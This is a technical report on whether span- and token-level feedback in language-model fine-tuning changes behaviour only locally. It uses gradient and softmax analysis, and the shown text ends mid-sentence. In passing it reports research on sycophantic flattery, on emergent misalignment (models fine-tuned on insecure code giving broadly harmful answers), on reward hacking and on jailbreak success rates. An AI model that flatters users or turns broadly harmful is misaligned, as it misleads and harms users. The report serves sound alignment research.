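# Does localized feedback produce localized changes in model behaviour?

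## What "localized" means, for feedback and for behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers and judgments of its own answers. This later training shapes a chatbot's tone and conduct as well as its skills. A judgment usually covers a whole answer, as when a person picks the better of two replies or a program gives a reply a single score. Developers can also give localized feedback, marking one sentence, reasoning step or word as bad and training against that part alone. People who use localized feedback mostly expect localized effects, so that the model drops the fault and otherwise behaves as before.

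Suppose a user pastes in an ordinary business plan and asks for comments. The model replies "This is an exceptionally insightful plan!" and then makes five sensible criticisms. A reviewer who wants to keep the criticisms and lose the flattery marks only the opening sentence as bad. Training on this mark and many like it will change the model, but how widely is a separate question, and the training formulas help show why.

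### How training changes token probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a complete text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ it reads:

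$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before it, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each factor depends on everything that came before, so a model can give "insightful" a high probability after one business plan and a low one after another. But every factor uses the same $\theta$, for every prompt.

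Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. It raises the average log-probability of their tokens:

$$J_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and a reward function $r$ scores them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that function is usually a second network, a reward model, which developers have trained to predict human preferences. The objective is a high average reward, less a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model:

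$$J_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL term measures the drift and $\beta$ sets its price. Preference optimization does without the separate reward model. Its best-known method, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced under the abbreviation DPO, takes pairs of responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and widens the gap between them:

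$$J_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

These look like three different procedures, but their gradients, the directions in which they push the weights, share a form. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, wrote it down, and Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, extended it to a large family of methods:

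$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Training treats tokens differently only through the coefficient $c_t$. A positive coefficient pushes the weights towards making the token more likely in its context, a negative one pushes them towards making it less likely, and a zero contributes nothing. In supervised fine-tuning, $c_t$ is 1 for every token. In REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithm, it is the reward of the whole response, repeated at every token. In DPO, it is one positive constant for every token of the preferred response and the negative of that constant for every token of the rejected one. The ordinary versions of all three methods therefore treat every token of a response alike. *ARCA* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to tokens, calls this uniformity "an arbitrary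 design choice".

### From one judgment per response to one per token

Granularity is the size of the unit that receives its own feedback. In the common formula, choosing a granularity means deciding which tokens share a coefficient. Suppose the reply about the business plan is 100 tokens long and the flattering sentence is 10 of them.

| Granularity | Tokens that share a judgment | The flattering reply |
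| --- | --- | --- |
| Response | All of them | One lowish score, which the 90 tokens of criticism share |
| Step | Those in one sentence or stage of reasoning | A score for the opening, a score for each criticism |
| Span | Those in a continuous marked stretch | −1 on the 10 marked tokens, 0 on the other 90 |
| Token | None | −1 on "exceptionally", perhaps, and 0 elsewhere |

Researchers have put the finer judgments in at different points. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, changed where the reward arrives. Standard RLHF pays a single reward at the last token of a response. Wu and colleagues pay one at the end of each segment, and use a separate reward model for each kind of error. Leaving out the drift penalty, the reward at token $t$ is

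$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j)$$

where $k$ runs over kinds of error, $j$ over segments, $T_j^k$ is the last token of a segment and $w_k$ is the weight the trainer gives to that kind of error. With one kind of error and one segment, the formula collapses back into the ordinary whole-response reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, go down to the token: a language model writes a critique, ties it to good and poor spans, and each token receives +1, −1 or 0 accordingly.

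In DPO the natural place for a weight is the log-probability of the response. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, worked with models that describe images, and asked annotators to correct the passages where a description departed from the picture. The corrected description becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. The method then scores each with

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

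where $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and $N$ stops longer responses from scoring higher. The unchanged words keep some weight, so this is a matter of emphasis.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) localizes the data instead. Annotators highlight spans they like or dislike and tick reasons from a list. The model rewrites the disliked spans one at a time, and each pair of successive versions becomes a training pair. When such a pair goes into the DPO formula above, the terms for tokens before the edit cancel, because both versions have the same words in the same context up to that point. The terms for tokens after the edit do not cancel, because their contexts differ.

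A local reward can also produce a coefficient that isn't local. Reinforcement learning credits each token with rewards that arrive after it, because earlier choices lead to later ones. In *Text2Grad*'s analysis, that credit fades by a factor of about 0.95 per token, so a token 20 places before a marked one still carries about 36% of the penalty, though a value model, which predicts the reward to come, offsets part of this. If the flattery had come at the end of the reply instead of the start, the last of the sensible criticisms would have received some of the penalty.

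### Localized in the text, in behaviour, in the network

People use "localized" for at least three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

Feedback is localized in the text when it falls on particular words. Trainers control this fairly directly, though the boundaries are less precise than a highlight suggests. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement between annotators on exact spans, which they attribute largely to each annotator marking only some of the things worth marking. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on exact boundaries, but reasonably high agreement on whether a given sentence contained a factual error.

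A change in behaviour is localized when the model acts differently in some situations and as before in the rest. Checking this requires testing the model on other prompts, including ones unrelated to the fault, because the marked text alone doesn't show how the model behaves elsewhere.

A change is localized in the network when training moves only some of the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed 5% to 30% of parameters across ten models and seven algorithms (they count DPO among them). *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left 70–95% of weights unchanged, compared with only about 5–15% for supervised fine-tuning. This sparsity gives little reason to expect localized changes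 in behaviour, because the changed weights in the work of Mukherjee and colleagues were scattered through nearly all of the network's parameter matrices and were enough to produce large gains in performance. The sparsity also does not depend on feedback that marks spans, since DPO ordinarily takes one preference per pair of whole responses.

This report tests the assumption that if a training signal applies only to certain words, only the matching behaviour will change. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement of a coding model, comes close to making this assumption with the phrase "localized training signal for the behavior we want to change". Cursor's method deals with long coding sessions in which one bad step, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, barely affects the final reward. The developers insert a short hint at the bad step, for instance a list of the available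 tools, and record how it shifts the model's probabilities. They then train the model, without the hint, towards the shifted probabilities for that turn only. Although the signal is limited to the text of one turn, the training changes weights that the model uses on every turn.

### Scope and spillover

The reviewer wants the change to generalize beyond the marked words. A penalty that only affected "This is an exceptionally insightful plan!" in response to that one business plan would be useless, because that exact conversation will never occur again. The question is whether the change generalizes as far as it should and no further.

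The scope of the feedback is the set of situations in which the trainer wants the change to apply. Spillover is any change in behaviour outside that scope. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of instructing a model to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. A request for a queue class in Python is in scope, and a question about the date of the Haitian revolution is out of scope. The informative cases are those the paper calls near-scope. For example, the question of whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing resembles the target but still calls for an answer in prose. The paper found that, with existing methods, the better a model followed feedback in scope, the more its behaviour changed out of scope.

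An instruction like that at least describes its scope. A highlight on a sentence does not. After training on the reviewer's marks, the model might end up in any of four conditions:

1. That wording goes. The model stops writing "exceptionally insightful" and writes "remarkably thoughtful".
2. Flattery goes. The model still praises good work and no longer praises ordinary work.
3. Praise of all kinds goes, including praise that a user has earned.
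4. The model becomes colder in general, or less honest.

The second is what the reviewer wanted, and the target behaviour of the training. The first falls short of the scope, the third overshoots it, and the fourth is a change of disposition, meaning a stable tendency that shows across many unrelated tasks. (Some researchers explain such changes by a persona, a bundle of dispositions that shift together.)

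Hitting the second result is harder than it looks, because flattery is not a property of words. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define it as the excess of the praise a response contains over the praise the situation warrants:

$$X = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

The warranted amount $W$ depends on the quality of the user's contribution and on the ability one would expect of that user. Their example is a model that congratulates people on simple arithmetic, which suits a five-year-old but is excessive for an engineer. The difference between the second result and the third therefore lies mostly in the prompt, where the reviewer marked nothing. The model conditions on the prompt, so it could learn this difference, but only if the marks come from a varied enough set of conversations. Vennemeyer and colleagues found flattery in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses on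 moral reasoning and 1.3% on economics questions, so a reviewer working through ordinary replies would collect marks mainly from one kind of conversation.

The formula's minimum is zero, so a model that never praised anyone would get a perfect score. A developer who tracked only this measure could not tell the third result from the second.

The evidence for the fourth result consists more of warnings than demonstrations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), on the varieties of sycophancy (excessive agreement with users or flattery of them), cautions that treating all agreement as one fault risks over-correcting politeness and cooperation. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tried to suppress sycophantic agreement by steering, which means adding a vector to the network's internal activations while it writes. This also reduced agreement with correct statements of fact, by 30% under neutrally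 worded prompts and by 3% under casual ones. Steering doesn't change the weights, so this is at most a hint about training, but it shows how suppressing a fault can also suppress an honest behaviour that looks like it.

### The case for expecting local effects

A commenter made an early version of the case in an online forum discussion of OpenAI's work on learning from human preferences. The commenter pointed out that complaints about a model's text often concern particular tokens. An annotator who reads "Paris, the capital of Canada" wants the word "Canada" to be less probable at that point. This is already a preference about next-token probabilities, which a language model produces. To the commenter, it seemed needlessly roundabout to convert it into a preference between whole responses and then hope that reinforcement learning would recover the original complaint.

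The argument is that if the complaint is local, the training signal should be local too. This is strongest for made-up facts, where one word is wrong and the preceding text is enough to show it. It fits flattery less well, since no single token in the reviewer's sentence is the mistake.

Later proponents mostly argue from credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a response earned its score. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) notes that invented content is often a small portion of an otherwise faithful response, so penalizing the whole response also penalizes the faithful part. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) points out more generally that a shared coefficient does not make every token's update equally beneficial. Wang and colleagues promise precise adjustments "instead of global nudges". Proponents can also point to *DeepSeekMath*,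 which reported better mathematics scores with step-level coefficients than with one per answer, and to span-level training, which has often improved results on the tasks it targets.

But some of this is an argument about efficiency. Suppose the score of a whole reply is the sum of the scores of its spans. In plain reinforcement learning without discounting, moving each reward from the end of the reply to the span that earned it leaves the average update the same, because a token's credit for rewards that came before it averages out to zero. The move does reduce noise, so the model learns faster and from fewer examples, but it is still being trained towards the same behaviour. Finer feedback changes what the model is trained towards only when it carries information the overall score lacked, or when the trainer departs from this plain scheme, for example by setting the coefficients of unmarked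 tokens to zero.

Yu and colleagues argue that correcting a response directs the feedback straight to the behaviour people prefer. They split the difference between a preferred and a rejected response into that behaviour, shallow features that happen to go along with it, and random variation in wording. Two responses written separately differ in all of these, so if the preferred ones also tend to use certain words, the model may learn the words. A response and its corrected version differ only where the annotator made a correction, which they say prevents reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing what people wanted.

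*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) also provides some support from inside models. It found that praise and agreement correspond to nearly independent directions in a network's activations, and that steering could raise or lower one with little effect on the other. If training follows the same division, a penalty on flattery could leave agreement unchanged, which counts against one way the fourth result could arise. The study doesn't bear on the third result, because it did not separate sincere praise from sycophantic praise.

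Corrected pairs do seem to remove accidental differences between the preferred and rejected responses outside the corrected passage, but several features can still change together inside it. The reviewer's sentence is flattering, but it is also warm, enthusiastic, positive about the user's work, and first in the reply. A model trained with a negative coefficient on its ten tokens could learn to avoid any of these features. It is also unsettled how fine a unit people should mark. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) observes that most work has pursued ever denser token-level signals and left underexplored which granularity is meaningful and stable for training.

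## What theory predicts: shared weights and displaced probability

Marking a span determines which tokens get a negative coefficient, but the resulting update changes weights that the model also uses for every other prompt. Because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, any probability the marked wording loses must go to other wording. Both facts lead to theoretical predictions about spillover, some of which researchers have tested on language models.

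### How one update changes another behaviour

Let $F(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the marked span. Let $B(\theta)$ be any other behaviour that one can express as a number, such as the log-probability that the model admits a mistake when a user asks about a tax form. The gradient $\nabla F$ lists how fast $F$ changes as each weight changes. To lower $F$, training moves the weights a short way against this gradient, with step size $\eta$:

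$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla F$$

For a small step, the change in the other behaviour is its own gradient times the movement:

$$\Delta B \approx \nabla B \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\;\nabla B\cdot\nabla F$$

The dot denotes the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights and the penalized span has gradient (1, 0). A step with $\eta = 1$ moves the weights by (−1, 0) and lowers the span's log-probability by 1. The same step lowers the log-probability of a behaviour with gradient (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, leaves that of a behaviour with gradient (0, 1) unchanged, and raises that of a behaviour with gradient (−0.6, 0.8) by 0.6.

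This formula does not include the topic, the wording or the trainer's intentions. If admitting mistakes and flattering business plans happen to depend on the same weights in the same way, penalising one also makes the other less likely.

The granularity of the feedback matters only through $\nabla F$. Setting the coefficients of the unmarked tokens to zero takes their gradients out of the sum, which changes the direction of the step. Suppose the sensible criticisms in the flattering reply have gradient (0, 1). Penalizing the whole reply then moves the weights by (−1, −1), and the behaviour with gradient (0.6, 0.8) falls by 1.4. Penalizing only the marked span lowers it by 0.6, which is less than half the spillover. But a behaviour with gradient (0.8, −0.6) falls by only 0.2 under the whole-reply penalty and by 0.8 under the span penalty, because the effects of the two gradients partly cancel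 when the whole reply is penalized. Finer marking has the advantage of removing the accidental contribution of the unmarked text, but it doesn't guarantee less spillover onto any particular behaviour.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the version of this formula that applies to a model's probabilities. After one update on a training prompt $x_u$ with response $y_u$, the log-probabilities on some other prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

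$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ describes how the training example pushes the model's outputs. $\mathcal{K}$ collects the inner products between the gradients at the two prompts, so it measures how similar the prompts are under this particular model. $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. A response of many tokens contributes one product $\mathcal{A}\mathcal{K}\mathcal{G}$ per token. Marking a span sets $\mathcal{G}$ to zero at the unmarked positions, which removes their products but leaves $\mathcal{K}$ unchanged.

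To see whether real models behave this way, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 examples and tracked responses that were not the training targets. Supervised fine-tuning on an answer also raised the probability of its paraphrases for a while, and it steadily raised the probability that the model would answer one training question with the answer to another. They suggest that this second effect causes some hallucinations. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one preference pair changed the probabilities of responses with related meanings in other pairs, which it calls "semantic spillover effects".

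### A lower bound on spillover

So far the overlap between gradients could be zero, in which case nothing spills over. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, ask how much spillover must occur when it isn't zero. Their model $f_\theta$ maps an input to one or more numbers. A trainer fine-tunes it on a few examples until it fits them, using squared error as the loss. The spillover loss is the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other population of inputs, $D$:

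$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\|f_{\hat\theta}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

where $\theta_0$ is the weights before fine-tuning and $\hat\theta$ the weights after it.

The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of directions formed by adding multiples of the gradients at the training examples. Gradient descent starts out moving inside this space. The tangent-space overlap, $\gamma$, measures how strongly movement in the space changes the outputs on $D$. $\gamma^2$ is the smallest average squared change in those outputs, per unit of movement, over all unit-length directions in the space. If $\gamma$ is above zero, every direction in the space changes the outputs on $D$ at least a little.

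In a linear model, $f_\theta(x) = \theta\cdot x$, the bound takes three steps.

1. Let $r_0$ be the vector of errors that the trainer wants to remove, the current outputs minus the targets. If $X$ is the matrix of training inputs, the movement $\Delta$ must satisfy $X\Delta = -r_0$. Gradient descent finds the shortest such movement, which lies in the tangent space.
2. The movement can't be arbitrarily short. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most by which $X$ can stretch a vector, then $\|\Delta\| \ge \|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$.
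3. Every unit of movement in the tangent space causes an average squared change of at least $\gamma^2$ on $D$. Therefore

$$\text{Spill} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\|\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

The earlier two-weight model fits this scheme because a linear model's gradient at an input is the input itself. Let the single training input be (1, 0), with an output that should fall by 1, and let half of $D$ be the input (0.6, 0.8) and the other half (0, 1). The only direction in the tangent space is (1, 0). Moving one unit along it changes the output by 0.6 at (0.6, 0.8) and by 0 at (0, 1), so $\gamma^2 = 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.18$. The spillover loss is 0.09, which equals the bound because there is only one training example.

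The theorem extends the result to non-linear models, up to a constant factor. In these models, the gradients change as the weights move, so the trajectory can leave the original tangent space and the linear approximation introduces errors. Awasthi and colleagues assume that the gradients change smoothly and that the required edit is small. The weights then stay close to their starting point, and both effects shrink faster than the main term, leaving essentially the linear case.

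This proof relies on an older result that a large network can fit a few examples while its weights barely move, a regime called lazy training. Theorists had mostly welcomed that result, but Awasthi and colleagues use it to show that the update is confined almost entirely to directions that also affect $D$.

### Why small steps and distant topics give little protection

The bound shows why keeping the weights near their original values may not reduce spillover. If every gradient in a model were ten times as long, the same edit would need a tenth of the movement, but each unit of movement would change the other outputs ten times as much, so the spillover would be the same. A small movement may only mean that the model is sensitive to changes in its weights. A strong enough penalty on movement would reduce spillover, but it would weaken the edit too.

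Awasthi and colleagues tested this on a small network with one attention layer. Penalizing distance from the original weights shortened the movement substantially, yet large overlap still produced large spillover. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports a related finding, that fine-tuning runs which moved the weights about equally far could differ widely in how well broad capabilities survived. (A penalty on changes in the model's outputs, like the KL term in reinforcement learning, is a different matter, because it measures drift in behaviour on whatever prompts it covers.)

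A lesson about business plans need not mostly affect prompts that resemble business plans. In the linear model, the change at an input $x$ is $\Delta\cdot x$, so an input far away in the same direction as $\Delta$ changes a lot, while a nearby one at right angles to $\Delta$ does not change at all. Awasthi and colleagues built two populations with the same centre and spread one of them out increasingly widely. Spillover onto that population grew as its points moved away from the training data, so distance does not always protect an input from spillover. However, the far-away points were also larger inputs, which respond more strongly to any change in a linear model's weights.

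The evidence from language models is less clear but supports the same conclusion. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad conduct leads to broadly harmful behaviour. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then compared the gradients of those answers with those of 6,000 insecure code samples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. In the Mistral model, the gradient of a random insecure sample was more similar to those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a random secure sample 86.5% of the time. In the Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, modestly above the 50% expected by chance. Because the models were already misaligned when Reddy and colleagues computed these gradients, the comparison shows a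 connection after the fact and doesn't test whether gradients could have predicted the misalignment.

Their second experiment is stronger, because it intervenes on the training data. From Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, they removed the 20% whose gradients aligned best with those of unsafe responses. They then attacked the resulting models with text strings optimized to make them comply with harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time on a small Qwen model, against 47.7% after training on the full dataset. Removing the 20% that a language model rated least safe after reading them barely helped (47.3%), so gradient similarity picked out something that the language model missed. The examples selected by gradient often looked innocuous, such as arithmetic told as a story or solutions in which a Python program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues stress that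 they haven't shown these features to be the cause.

### How far the bound reaches

The theorem in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* is narrower than the title might suggest. It uses squared-error loss, whereas language models train on log-probabilities. It also assumes few training examples, and the bound weakens as their number grows. Each new example can add a direction to the tangent space, and $\gamma$ depends on the direction that affects $D$ least, so adding examples can only lower $\gamma$ or leave it unchanged. After ten thousand marked spans, the guaranteed minimum spillover might be close to zero even if the actual spillover is large. The bound is therefore probably weak for a reviewer's full set of marks.

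The experiments used linear models, two-layer networks and the one-layer attention model. The main experiment drew each of its two populations from near a six-dimensional subspace and varied how many dimensions the two subspaces shared. In the linear model, average spillover after fine-tuning on 32 examples rose from about 0.003 with no shared dimensions to 0.156 with all six shared, and in the attention model it rose from 0.006 to 0.149. These results match the theory closely. Awasthi and colleagues say a more detailed empirical study is needed to confirm the mechanism in real language models.

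When the two populations in that experiment share all six dimensions, they are the same kind of data, and most people would call a change that carries over from one to the other generalization. The theorem applies to any population, inside or outside the intended scope. The reviewer wants the tangent space to overlap with flattering replies to other business plans, but it is a problem if it also overlaps with deserved praise or with honesty.

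Both the simple formula and the theorem assume that a network's response to weight changes is close to linear. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approximation to analyse fine-tuning, but cites results in which it doesn't always hold. Where it fails, the first training step can leave a behaviour unchanged and the second can change it. Suppose the log-probability of the penalized span is $\theta_1 + \theta_1\theta_2$, and both weights start at zero. Its gradient is (1, 0), so a behaviour with log-probability $\theta_2$, whose gradient is (0, 1), should be unaffected. A step of size 0.5 takes the weights to (−0.5, 0), where the gradient for the penalized span is (1, −0.5). A second step of the same size takes them to (−1, 0.25), which raises the other behaviour's log-probability by 0.25.

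Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) base a theory of safety loss on this bending in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, that fine-tuning initially avoids them, and that the curvature of the training loss steers the weights back towards them. Under these assumptions, movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with the fourth power of training time, so a model could look stable for a while and then deteriorate fast.

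The experiments support only part of this. With ordinary fine-tuning, overlap between the finished update and the sensitive directions mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones. With LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, the overlap did not clearly separate them. The experiments did not measure the curvature term, which would take too much computation at this scale, so the mechanism that gives the fourth power remains a conjecture for real models.

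Finding the relevant directions can also be harder than the formula suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified directions in a model's internal activations that several kinds of bad training data share. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but applying the same projection to the weight gradient left it at 26.6%. The inner-product formula still holds for a small enough step, because it follows from calculus, but knowing which activations matter evidently doesn't tell a developer which part of the weight update to remove. Activations were also informative in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which found that the more the activations on training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them.

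### Where the probability goes

Even on the prompt that the reviewer marked, a penalty specifies only what should become less likely. Suppose that, given the business plan, the model has four ways to open its reply: the flattering wording A with probability 0.5, a flattering paraphrase B with 0.3, a neutral opening with 0.15 and a critical one with 0.05. (A real model chooses token by token, but the arithmetic is the same.) The network gives each option a score called a logit, $z$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

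$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If training lowers only A's logit until A has probability 0.1, the other options split the freed 0.4 in proportion to their existing probabilities. B rises to 0.54, neutral to 0.27 and critical to 0.09. A's exact wording is now one-fifth as likely, but the total probability of flattery has only fallen from 0.8 to 0.64. Reducing A's probability to zero would still leave flattery at 0.6.

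An actual gradient step does worse, because it changes the other logits as well. The derivative of $\log p_A$ is $1 - p_A$ with respect to A's own logit and $-p_v$ with respect to the logit of any other option $v$. A penalty of strength $\beta$ therefore makes these changes:

$$\Delta z_A = -\beta(1-p_A), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\beta\, p_v \quad (v \neq A)$$

Each alternative's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has, so B's rises twice as much as the neutral opening's and six times as much as the critical one's. A single step large enough to lower A's probability to 0.1 brings B's to 0.64, and the two flattering openings still have a combined probability of 0.74.

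| Opening | Before | Only A's logit falls | One gradient step against A | Step against A and towards neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, flattering | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, flattering paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Critical | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| All flattery (A + B) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

In the last column, the trainer also supplies a neutral replacement, and training raises its logit by as much as it lowers A's. Flattery falls to 0.37 because the feedback now specifies where the probability should go. This is one reason to rewrite a bad span instead of only highlighting it.

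### The squeezing effect

Penalties have their strangest effects when the penalized option is already unlikely. In the earlier example of four openings, penalizing the critical one with $\beta = 1$ lowers its probability from 0.05 to 0.01. A's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.58, a gain larger than the critical opening's entire starting probability. The rest of that gain comes from B, which falls from 0.30 to 0.28, and the neutral opening, which falls from 0.15 to 0.12, although the penalty targeted neither.

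Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, they prove that penalizing an option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. Whether the remaining options gain or lose probability depends on the distribution. The effect is stronger when the model already puts most of its probability on a few options and when the penalized option is less likely. Both conditions are common in DPO, especially when the rejected responses come from people or another model, which the model being trained would seldom have written. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, nearly every response they tracked lost probability, including the preferred ones. The gains went to text made up of the model's most likely next tokens, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data.

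Later work has mostly confirmed and extended the effect. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a stronger penalty spreads the remaining probability less evenly over the alternatives unless they all started out equal. A proposition in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) states that if a model has several dominant options, the lost probability goes mainly to those that remain. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces squeezing in a bare softmax model without language, which suggests that neither the neural network nor the text causes it.

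Displaced probability should be somewhat less of a problem for marked spans than for the rejected responses in Ren and Sutherland's runs. The model wrote the flattering sentence itself, so the sentence was probably not rare to begin with. But it becomes rare if training succeeds, and any further penalties then apply to a sentence that is already unlikely.

The form of the penalty also affects which tokens inside the span are pushed down most. Besides "exceptionally", the reviewer's mark covers ordinary words such as "is" and "an". A penalty on the log-probability pushes down a token's own logit in proportion to $1 - p$, so "an" at probability 0.95 gets a push of 0.05 and "exceptionally" at 0.1 gets 0.9. Some methods instead use an unlikelihood penalty, which raises $\log(1-p)$. Its push is proportional to $p$, as *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, so "an" gets 0.95 and "exceptionally"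 gets 0.1. The paper warns that this can damage a model's fluency and proposes a bounded penalty to avoid the problem.

Negative feedback is useful when the model's most likely alternatives are good, because it moves probability to them. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) studied penalties in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, at positions where the model was uncertain about the next token. The penalties moved probability to other plausible tokens and improved both accuracy and diversity. Penalizing flattery may help less, because a model that habitually flatters probably has more flattery as its second choice, whereas a model partway through a calculation often has a reasonable one.

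### Likelihood displacement

The logits in a language model are tied together, although we assumed in the table's last column that training can move each one separately. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, a hidden embedding, and each token's logit is the inner product of $h$ with that token's unembedding, a fixed-length vector. Tokens with related meanings tend to have related unembeddings, so a change in $h$ that raises one token's logit also changes the logits of related tokens.

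Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that DPO can make a preferred response much less likely even when the feedback is as local as possible. They trained three models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred and rejected responses were one token each. In every case the preferred token became less likely at some point in training, even though its probability rose relative to that of the rejected token. They call this likelihood displacement. For representative pairs, they report the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

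| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
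| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The gains do little harm when they go to variants of the preferred token, such as the same word with a space in front of it. The alarming cases are those where the preferred and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing and a token with the opposite meaning gains. A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.2, and DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". DPO moves $h$ in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected one, which is −1 − (−1.2) = +0.2. If $h$ moves by that amount, the logit of "No" falls by 0.2 and that of "Never" by 0.24, so "No" gains on "Never" as intended. But the logit of "Yes" rises by 0.2, because "No" differs from "Never" in this example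 only in being slightly closer to "Yes".

This is the inner-product formula again. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that one DPO step changes the probability of the preferred response $y_w$, given a rejected response $y_l$, in proportion to

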